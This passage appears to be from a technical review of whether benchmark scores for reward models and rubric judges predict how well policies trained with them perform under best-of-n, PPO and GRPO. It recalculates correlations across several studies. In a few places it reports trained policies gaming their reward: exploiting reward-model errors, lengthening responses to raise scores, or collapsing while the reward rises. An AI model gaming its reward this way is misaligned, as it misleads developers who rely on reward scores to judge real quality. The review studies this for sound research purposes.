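| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

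The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one with the highest produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark did identify the reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled by training them on reversed preferences. Among reasonably good reward models, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy.

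Part of this levelling-off may come from how the results were chosen. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from runs with various settings, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed counts the same as one that stayed at its peak. The choice of checkpoint can change which judge looks better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before answering, peaked at an Elo rating of 803 under a reference judge, higher than the peak of a policy trained on the same judge without fine-tuning. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

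#### Lineage and prompts

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. The matched reward models improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Malik and colleagues call this an effect of model lineage, although Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a tokenizer, and differ only in their later training. Reducing the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not remove the gap.

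In the best-of-16 tests, these reward models chose well among responses that the policy wrote before training, so a general failure to judge Tulu's writing is unlikely to be the cause. Their scores may have varied too little within each group of responses, which the theorem by Razin and colleagues links to slow training, or they may have misjudged responses that became common only during training. Malik and colleagues also found, on 977 prompts, that reward models tend to favour text from their own model family. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's habits, but the experiments do not test this.

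Three reward models from one other lineage, all used on a single policy, are weak evidence for a general rule. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tulu model with GRPO separately on each of 17 reward models with varying base models. They tested the resulting policies on cultural knowledge and culturally appropriate answers in several languages. Scores on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while scores on their own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%, a correlation above 0.77. GPT-4o helped write the cultural benchmark's prompts and graded two of the three outcome tests, which may have raised the latter figure. Still, a benchmark on the same subject as the outcome tests predicted the results of reinforcement learning despite differences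 in lineage.

Mismatched training data had a smaller effect in the PPO experiment. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. In an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues report a similar effect from mismatched responses. GRPO gave a win rate of 26.8% with a reward model trained on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and 22.4% with one trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training on both sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on HealthBench, a medical test, unchanged at 0.30. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the Gemini pairs taught the reward model surface features that a language model judge rates highly.

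### How the choice of reward models changes the correlation

The scores that Malik and colleagues published make it possible to recalculate the correlation for different subsets of their 17 reward models.

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All except the lowest-scoring one | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Matched lineage and prompts | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
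| Benchmark score of at least 49.8 | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Matched, with a score of at least 49.8 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

For PPO, the conclusion from the same experiment depends on which reward models are included. Most of the 0.72 correlation comes from a single reward model that no developer would consider using. It scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below chance, and the policy trained with it fell from 54.1 to 38.0. Among the 14 reward models that a developer might plausibly consider, those with higher scores generally produced worse policies.

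Some of this follows from the arithmetic of correlation. Suppose that outcomes rise in a straight line with benchmark scores and that the scatter around the line is constant. If the standard deviation of the scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.87 would drop to 0.66 in a group with half the spread of scores and to 0.40 in a group with a quarter of it. The benchmark would be just as accurate, but the differences it measured would be smaller relative to everything else that affects the outcome.

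Leaving out the three spoiled reward models reduces the standard deviation of benchmark scores from 18.1 to 6.6 points. For best-of-16, the formula predicts a drop in correlation from 0.91 to 0.63, close to the actual 0.65. For PPO, it predicts a drop from 0.72 to 0.35, so the narrower range cannot explain why the correlation became negative. It became negative because the five mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores but gave poor results in training. Without them, the correlation is −0.26, and the nine outcomes are so close together that this could easily be noise.

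A reported correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which reward models it includes. If some are deliberately bad, a high correlation may show only that the benchmark can detect a useless judge. A developer choosing between two good judges needs to know the correlation among good judges, preferably ones that suit the policy to be trained.

### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

In best-of-16, every reward model chose from the same stored responses, so the results could differ only because of the models' scores. There were no training settings to tune, and random differences between samples affected all the reward models alike. The task also resembles the benchmark, where the reward model picks the best of four responses. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter in the benchmark, and Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't matter for best-of-n either.

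Best-of-n also limits how far a bad judge can move the output. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for sixteen samples. The judge may select a response it overrates, but the policy itself doesn't change. PPO can train the policy to produce more such responses, so a small fault in the judge may grow over thousands of updates. The outcome of PPO also depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty and the stopping point.

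*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models under best-of-n and PPO, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy and a separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, as the measure of true quality. Three of the reward models performed similarly in best-of-n, but under PPO the policies trained on two of them soon deteriorated because they learned to exploit errors in the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a related problem with a 7-billion-parameter policy. With a small reward model, reward scores rose largely because responses got longer, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable. RewardBench scores tracked the quality of the reward models overall, but the final result depended more on how easily the policy could exploit the reward model.

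The RewardBench 2 data don't support replacing the benchmark with a best-of-n trial on the actual policy to predict PPO results, though such a trial takes much less compute than training. The correlation between the best-of-16 result and the PPO result is −0.54 among the 14 reward models with reasonable scores, and −0.11 among the nine matched ones.

### Earlier studies and what later work changed

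#### Reward models with known amounts of noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, followed Gao and colleagues in using a reward model as the true reward. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine acted as judges, which gave 90 combinations. They measured the outcome as

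(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

where J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised on the judge, and π\* is the policy optimised directly on the true reward. A value of 1 means that the judge worked as well as the true reward would have.

Accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. The 90 combinations reuse ten reward models and their policies, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent trials would. Flipping labels at random also produces a fairly simple set of judges that differ mainly in how noisy their training data was. In a separate best-of-n test, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of one dataset. These models had similar accuracies, which is probably why the correlation was much lower than among reward models ranging from 0.5 to 72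 billion parameters.

Even in the main experiment, accuracy was a poor guide to which judge would produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate judge each time, found where its policy ranked, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. It would be 1 if the most accurate judge always produced the best policy, and 0.5 if its policy always ranked second.

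They also worked out what accuracy would imply if a judge's score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If d is the share of the gain in the judge's score that is real, their formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

Half of the apparent gain is real at 75% accuracy, and about nine-tenths is real at 90%. Real judges did not follow this curve reliably. When the reward model trained on clean labels served as the true reward, true quality hardly declined as best-of-n selection grew stronger. True quality eventually fell under nearly every judge when the true reward was instead the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, even though some of these judges were about as accurate as judges in the first case.

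Benchmark accuracy was most informative for PPO on pairs of very good and middling responses, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. This fits the argument that errors among the best responses matter more as optimisation goes further. Replacing the stored responses with ones from the policy itself raised the Spearman correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. Like the reweighting test by Shang and colleagues, this is evidence against the idea that using responses from the starting policy is enough to fix a benchmark.

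#### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model to write correct and incorrect responses, and varies their length and formatting. This stops a reward model from doing well just by recognising a stronger model's style. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the results of policies trained with PPO on tests of mathematics, coding and safety, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

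This comparison used only four reward models. The p-values correspond to twelve data points, which is what four reward models in three domains would give, and results from the same policy are not independent. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy differently across domains. For mathematics and safety they counted only pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style, and for coding they counted pairs with matching styles. There are sensible reasons for this choice, but it makes a strong correlation more likely to arise by chance.

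#### Human votes on the trained policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people compare policies trained with different reward models. They took nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and had each one rank 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the top-ranked response became the preferred one, and a response at a random rank became the rejected one. They used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs, then collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies through Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models.

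The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the untrained model, but within the margin of error. Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce lower-rated policies. Frick and colleagues proposed another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with one part based on human preferences and another on verifiably correct answers. Its best measures had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one of them.

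Those figures are the best of many combinations of measure and category, tried on only nine reward models, so some of their advantage over RewardBench is probably luck. The human preference data also came from Chatbot Arena, the same platform where Frick and colleagues measured the outcome. DPO fixes its training pairs in advance, so the policy has less chance than under PPO to find new responses that the reward model overrates. In that respect the experiment is closer to best-of-n.

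Malik and colleagues later ran their 17 reward models on all of these benchmarks. Their published scores give the following correlations with the PPO results.

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | The 14 with RewardBench 2 scores of at least 49.8 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 |

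Scores on all five benchmarks correlate strongly and positively with training results across the full group of reward models, but negatively among the better ones. The negative relationship that Frick and colleagues found is therefore not limited to RewardBench, and newer benchmarks can also have it. The human preference part of PPE is the least bad, but it still doesn't usefully rank the better reward models. The causes may differ between the two studies. In the PPO runs, mismatched reward models account for much of the effect. In the DPO study, the reward models covered a narrow range near the top of RewardBench, and some developers may have tuned theirs for it. Malik and colleagues suggest this because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other groups' reward models than for their own.

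### What applies to judges that read a criterion

The effect of range is a property of correlations, so it applies to any judge. If a criterion-following benchmark includes very weak judges, its scores can correlate strongly with training outcomes and still not rank the best judges correctly. The contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning should also hold for criterion-following judges, since a policy can still find responses that the judge overrates, even when the judge is given a criterion.

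RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following domain is its closest test of criterion-following. Each of the 160 prompts includes a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks whether a response obeys it. Each prompt has four responses, and only one obeys the constraint. All four come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar, so a reward model can't do well merely by preferring better writing. General reward models find this domain harder than most of the others. The best score is 66.3%, and several reward models near the top of the overall ranking score around 40%.

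In the PPO runs, scores in this domain predicted policy performance no better than the overall score did. A Tulu-based reward model that scored 31.2% produced a policy at 60.2, and another that scored 40.0% produced one at 59.8. A Llama-based reward model scored 45.0%, but its policy reached only 56.4. With 160 prompts, each reward model's score has a standard error of about four points, so the first two may differ less than they appear to. The policy's score is also an average over nine tests, which could hide an improvement in instruction following alone. The cultural benchmark suggests that a fairer trial would compare scores on precise instructions with how well the trained policy follows them.

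It is less clear how lineage affects a prompted judge. All 17 reward models in the PPO experiment were language models converted to output a single number, and most of them shared a recent ancestor with the policy. A developer who prompts a large commercial model to apply a rubric nearly always uses a judge from a different family than the policy. If lineage mattered as much for prompted judges, most rubric-based training would work poorly.

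*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges closer to these, which write an explanation before choosing between two responses. Two of the judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within one percentage point of each other on each of three benchmarks. The paper used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

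They attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that did not match the reference, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether the judges' explanations matched them. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, which could have contributed to the difference. In either case, accuracy on the three benchmarks did not predict that one of the runs would fail.

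A conventional reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, because its output has many decimal places. But when Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several of the four candidates the same rating. RewardBench 2 awards partial credit for such ties, but a group of responses with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal. The 17 PPO runs could not reveal this problem, so their results may overstate how well rubric judges with similar accuracy would perform.

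## Correlations reported for criterion-following benchmarks themselves

Researchers have checked very few criterion-following benchmarks against the results of using the judges for selection or training. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) compares benchmark scores with best-of-8 results for up to 15 judges. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) uses best-of-16 and PPO with six reward models, but does not show those models the criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) comes closest to a test with GRPO. It measures how accurately up to 12 judges apply rubric items and trains policies with each judge as the reward, but its measurements are not a published benchmark. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) reports no downstream check.

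| Benchmark | Labels | Downstream check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | People, for each constraint | Best-of-8, with 12 judges using a checklist and 15 without one | Correlations of 0.87 and 0.95 |
| Personalized RewardBench | Pairs written by a language model to fit or violate a user's rubric, checked by people | Best-of-16 and PPO, 6 reward models | Rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 |
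| Rubric items from HealthBench and PRBench | Three frontier models | GRPO, up to 12 judges | Very weak judges stand out, but the ranking is unreliable |
| RubricEval | Six language models, with a human spot check | None reported | – |
| RubricBench | Human preferences and human rubrics | None in the main text | – |
| RABench | Four language models, vetted by people | Training with a few judges | Too few judges for a useful correlation |
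| PrincipleBench | People | Training with a few judges | Too few judges for a useful correlation |
| PointRubric | GPT-4o, with a human spot check | Training with a few judges | Too few judges for a useful correlation |

### IF-RewardBench and best-of-8

IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions, each with a checklist of about five constraints and about seven responses from a single language model. Some are single requests, while others involve a longer conversation or a system prompt (standing instructions that take priority over the user's). For most instructions, two people judged each response on each constraint and a third settled disagreements. One response ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more, so nobody has to decide which constraint matters most. A judge's score is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the judge orders every such pair correctly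 and about 0 if it guesses.

Wen and colleagues tested judges in two formats. In the first, the judge receives a checklist and marks each constraint yes or no, and the response's score is the share marked yes. In the second, the judge compares whole responses in pairs and has to find the constraints in the prompt without a checklist. Gemini 3 Pro did best in the first format, with a τ of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for people. Most judges were much better at confirming that a response satisfied a constraint than at noticing a violation.

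The downstream check used 300 new prompts from a chat platform, excluding any that closely resembled the benchmark's. For each prompt, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses, and people marked whether each response met each constraint. The judge then picked one of the eight, and the outcome was the average share of constraints that its picks satisfied. Since the prompts were new and people did the scoring, neither shared prompts nor a shared model judge can explain the correlation. However, the benchmark was built with the same 16 models and the same annotation procedure, so this best-of-8 test is close to repeating the benchmark on new prompts.

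Wen and colleagues found that IF-RewardBench scores correlated much more strongly with best-of-8 results than scores from three earlier benchmarks did, using Somers' D, a rank correlation. They also published each judge's scores, which give the following Pearson correlations.

| Benchmark | Checklist, all 12 judges | Checklist, without the two strongest | Whole responses, all 15 judges | Whole responses, without the two strongest |
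|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| IFBench | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The correlation for IF-RewardBench stays high without the weakest judges. The checklist correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.93 without the two lowest-scoring judges, and the whole-response correlation is still 0.94 without the six lowest-scoring. The correlation depends more on the two strongest judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The other ten checklist judges picked responses that satisfied, on average, between 80.7% and 82.4% of constraints, a narrow range for 300 prompts.

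IF-RewardBench is clearly better than earlier benchmarks at predicting best-of-8 rankings only when judges compare whole responses. In that setting, it ranks 96 of 105 pairs of judges in the same order as best-of-8, while the other three benchmarks match on 83 to 85. When judges use checklists, it matches on 57 of 66 pairs, while RewardBench 2's instruction-following domain and IFBench, which didn't give judges a checklist, each match on 55. For these 12 judges, a simpler test of instruction following predicted the best-of-8 order almost as well as a test of how well they apply supplied criteria.

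IF-RewardBench is also a poor predictor of which format helps a judge pick better responses. All 12 judges that worked in both formats had a higher τ with the checklist, but eight of them picked better responses without it. GLM-4.6's τ was 0.42 with the checklist and 0.27 without, but the responses it picked satisfied 81.7% of constraints with the checklist and 83.7% without.

Ties may be part of the reason, because Wen and colleagues averaged the quality of responses that tied for a judge's top score. Rankings built from many pairwise comparisons produce fewer ties than checklist scores do. Prompts in which the user contradicts the system prompt also lower the whole-response scores on the benchmark. On a subset with many such conflicts, GLM-4.6 had a τ of −0.57 because judges tended to favor responses that followed the user. If such conflicts were rare among the 300 new prompts, this weakness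 would have had little effect on the best-of-8 results.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal answers, reports an even higher correlation, though it tests preferences between answers more than the use of supplied criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and best-of-4 results was 0.976 for ten selected reward models, which means that the two rankings differ only by two swaps of adjacent models. The best-of-4 test used just 50 prompts from each of two other benchmarks, and the models in fifth and tenth place scored 52.4 and 50.9. Differences this small could easily change in another sample of prompts, so the near-perfect match is probably partly due to luck.

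### Personalized RewardBench, best-of-16 and PPO

Ma and colleagues built 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a rubric describing what the particular user asking it wants. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid satisfying it. People rated both highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

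The six reward models in the correlation study saw only the question and the response. They could beat chance because some users' wishes overlap with what most readers like, such as clear structure and practical advice. Their scores therefore measure how well general taste matches personal rubrics. Given the rubric and the user's history, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 98% to 99% of pairs, so the benchmark would barely separate strong judges if it supplied the rubric.

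The policy was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored the policy's responses to the benchmark's questions against the benchmark's rubrics. The correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, even though reusing the questions and rubrics should raise it. With six judges, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues compared these figures with correlations of 0.03 to 0.14 for two older sets of personalised preferences, but six judges are too few to establish that difference.

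The paper defends the ranking on the grounds that each model's accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per subject. This makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, but the sample is still only six reward models. The paper also gives two sets of average accuracies, with the largest Skywork model at 68.5% in one and 62.0% in the other. Using the second set raises the best-of-16 correlation from 0.26 to 0.43 and leaves the PPO correlation unchanged.

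One judge accounts for much of the poor result. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest benchmark accuracy, at 54%, but its PPO policy scored 0.329, close to the best policy's 0.333 and well above the untrained model's 0.136. Excluding this judge raises the correlations to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO, so it may be hiding a real correlation among the other five. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, a single very weak judge had the opposite effect, producing most of the correlation with PPO.

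The PPO outcomes were also erratic. The policy trained with the largest Skywork model as the judge scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions, 0.04 on the arts and 0.02 on society, although the judge's benchmark accuracy was between 67% and 72% in all three. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have contributed. Repeated runs would show how much of the ranking comes from the judges and how much from unstable training.

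Ma and colleagues also report a more impressive figure, an NDCG of about 0.92 for both uses. NDCG, a measure borrowed from search engines, gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six judges and their formula, placing the best judge first gives about two-thirds of the maximum score alone. The larger InternLM2-7B model came first on the benchmark, in best-of-16 and in PPO, so the NDCG is high even though the rest of the order is unreliable.

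### Rubric accuracy and GRPO

The choice of judge can make a large difference to rubric-based training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics with five judges, and the results varied substantially. A benchmark that could predict this variation would be useful.

Plesner and colleagues come closest to testing whether benchmark scores predict how well a judge works as a training reward. They screened 52 language models as judges and chose 12 for further work. They measured accuracy by comparing each judge's yes/no verdicts on stored responses with those of three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They summarised the agreement as F1, which combines the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that were right with the share of satisfied criteria that it found. They then used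 GRPO to train Qwen3 policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. The reference judges scored the trained policies on tasks not used to measure accuracy.

Accuracy, measured by F1, helped identify the worst judge but was less useful for choosing among better ones. On hard medical questions, LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54, and policies trained with it as the judge did poorly. Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, but the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them both scored 0.34. On the full medical set, GPT-oss 20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the policy trained with GPT-oss scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok.

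The clearest failure came from using Qwen3 8B to judge a policy trained from the same model. The judge's F1 was about 0.76, nearly equal to Gemma 4 26B's, but the resulting policy was one of the worst and did worse than the untrained one, while Gemma's was one of the best. Plesner and colleagues list the failed runs in their tables but leave this judge out of the graphs that plot accuracy against training results, which makes the relationship look more consistent than it was.

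The same three models supplied the labels and the final scores. Any bias they share should strengthen the correlation, because a judge with that bias would look more accurate and would also train a policy that the three models favour. The weak correlation is therefore more convincing than a strong one would have been. However, the F1 scores come from only 20 hard tasks, plus 20 easier ones for the mixed set, so small differences between judges may be noise. Some runs also did not finish because of cost or unstable services, so the set of judges varies between comparisons.

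F1 also treats every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. A judge can have a high F1 and still make most of its mistakes on the few criteria that decide which response in a group scores highest. Plesner and colleagues point out this mismatch but do not test whether it explains their results.

Training results can improve while a judge's accuracy falls. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-oss-20B judge each criterion in two ways, as true or false and on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale made its verdicts less accurate in all four settings, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models. Policies trained with the scale still had higher average scores in seven of eight comparisons, though most of the gains were small. The scale also produced fewer ties among responses to the same prompt, which gave GRPO more differences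 to learn from. By contrast, having the judge give its verdict before its explanation usually improved both accuracy and training results.

### Benchmarks with no downstream check

RubricEval's format is the second closest to rubric-based training, after PointRubric's. In each of its 3,486 examples, the judge decides whether one response satisfies one rubric item. Pan and colleagues took real responses from nine language models and labeled them in stages. Four models first marked the whole rubric, and the researchers dropped the items on which all four agreed. The four models then marked each remaining item separately, and the items on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the items on which those two agreed became the hard set. People agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160 items.

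This procedure affects the ranking of judges. The hard set contains only items on which the first four models disagreed, which lowers their scores. Two of the four, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 63% and 56%. The highest score, 85%, went to o3, which had helped decide the labels. It would make sense to exclude the models that took part in the labelling before using the hard set to predict training results.

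Pan and colleagues also had three judges score the same set of responses. When each judge marked a whole rubric at once without reasoning, the average share of criteria satisfied ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. Marking items one at a time with reasoning narrowed the range to between 62% and 74%. Such differences matter when judge scores are used to measure how good a model is, but may matter less in GRPO, where equal leniency towards every response in a group cancels out. RubricEval counts a lenient judge's extra acceptances as errors in both cases.

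RubricBench would be hard to validate as a predictor of training results using current judges. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the human-written rubrics, six scored between 82.5% and 85.3%, and GPT-4o mini scored 73.4%. With 1,147 pairs, each score has a standard error of about one point, so most of the differences among the top six could be noise. A correlation between these scores and training results would depend mainly on how well the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as judge performed.

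## Matched training runs in which only the judge changes

In a matched comparison, the training runs differ only in the judge, so any difference between the finished policies comes from the judge or from chance. If the researchers also measured each judge's static accuracy, they can check whether the more accurate judges produced better policies.

Few groups report both static scores for a set of judges and the results of training with each one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes separate GRPO runs as the strongest test of the judges it compares, but uses a best-of-eight tournament instead because of the cost. Xie and colleagues did report both, on a small scale, for five rubric judges.

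### Four probes and a generative judge

Xie and colleagues built their judges from Qwen3 language models in two ways. A *generative judge* reads the question, the response and one criterion, then writes 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In a *probe*, the language model reads the same text but writes nothing. Instead, a small classifier converts the model's *hidden state* at the last token (the list of numbers the model has computed by that point) into a probability that the response satisfies the criterion. Xie and colleagues trained only the classifier, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels, and left the language model unchanged. The reward is the usual weighted average of these probabilities.

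The correct verdict can often be read from a small model's hidden state even when the model writes the wrong one. On 4,518 verdicts from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the probe was right and the generative judge wrong in 33.0% of cases, and the reverse was true in 7.8%. Most of the generative judge's errors came from accepting criteria that the response did not meet. For example, one question asked for the main process that releases energy in stars, and a response named hydrogen fusion without explaining where the energy comes from. The generative judge accepted a criterion that required the explanation, while GPT-4o and the probe rejected it.

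Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts with rubrics, using GRPO with four sampled responses per prompt and the same random seed. Xie and colleagues compared the policies at step 800 of a planned 1,000. GPT-4o scored each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts against their rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.232 out of 1.

The static scores come from RaR-Science-Static, which has the same kind of questions and rubrics. They are *macro-F1* scores, which average the F1 for satisfied criteria and the F1 for unsatisfied ones. A judge that accepts nearly everything therefore scores badly even if most criteria are satisfied.

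| Judge | Static macro-F1 | Score after training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate judge trained the second best. Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. From lowest to highest, the static ranks in the table are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the training ranks are 4, 2, 5, 3, 1. The differences between them are 3, 0, 2, 1 and 4, and their squares add up to 30. With n = 5 judges,

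ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − 180/120 = −0.5

### How little five results show

Five judges are too few for a correlation of −0.5 to show that accuracy is harmful. If static accuracy had no relation to the training outcome, a correlation of −0.5 or lower would still occur 22.5% of the time (27 of the 120 possible orderings). The correlation is also fragile. The policies trained with the 4B probe and the generative judge differ by only 0.006, and swapping their ranks changes the correlation to −0.2. Removing the 8B probe instead changes it to 0.

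All five confidence intervals overlap. Those for the 1.7B and 8B probes overlap only between 0.573 and 0.575, and overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If we treat the two scores as independent, the gap of 0.137 is about 2.7 standard errors, so the 8B probe probably trained a worse policy than the 1.7B probe. This conclusion needs some caution because the gap is the largest of ten possible gaps between pairs of judges. The 1.7B probe's lead over the 4B probe and the generative judge is only about one standard error.

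The intervals account for the choice of 100 test prompts but not for variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from one seed. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who trained smaller policies on similar science data, did repeat their runs. The standard deviation between runs was usually below 0.02, although it reached 0.07 in one case. If the runs by Xie and colleagues were about as stable, a different seed could easily reorder the middle three judges but would be unlikely to close the gap between the 1.7B and 8B probes.

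Xie and colleagues fitted the benchmarked probes on 1,000 questions with two responses each, but fitted the main reward probe separately on 450 responses, so the static scores may not carry over to the probes used as rewards. The amount of training data had a modest effect on the 1.7B probe, whose macro-F1 was 0.834 with 1,000 questions, 0.818 with 250 and 0.805 with 100. The choice of responses mattered more, since adding answers from two other model families to the test set lowered the score to 0.741. Xie and colleagues report no such checks for the other sizes. The four probes might have ranked differently as fitted for rewards, especially since the intervals around the static scores of the 1.7B and 4B probes also overlap.

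Whether the generative judge ranks last depends on the benchmark. On PointRubric, its weighted accuracy was 0.888, ahead of the 1.7B probe's 0.875. Using PointRubric scores for all five judges gives a rank correlation of −0.4, so the overall result barely changes. However, the generative judge no longer looks like a poor judge that trained a good policy. Its low macro-F1 may also exaggerate its weakness as a reward if it was lenient like the 1.7B generative judge, because leniency towards a whole group cancels out in GRPO.

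GPT-4o labelled the data for the probes and also graded the policies, which should favour policies trained with probes. This makes the generative judge's result more impressive, since the judge did not use those labels and still produced a better policy than three of the four probes.

Xie and colleagues tried different KL penalties, response lengths, checkpoints and amounts of data for fitting the probes before settling on a protocol, but they don't report those results. If most of the trials used the 1.7B probe, the final settings may suit that probe better than the others.

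The improvement over the untrained policy is much more certain than the ranking of judges. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, a human annotator preferred the policy trained with the 1.7B probe 72 times and the untrained policy 6 times. That probe also took less than a tenth of the generative judge's scoring time. A developer could reasonably choose the probe for these reasons, even without evidence that its static score predicted its success.

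### Whether saturation explains the 8B probe's result

Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe failed because of saturation. They looked at the rewards three of the judges gave at step 800.

| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% |
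| 8B generative | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

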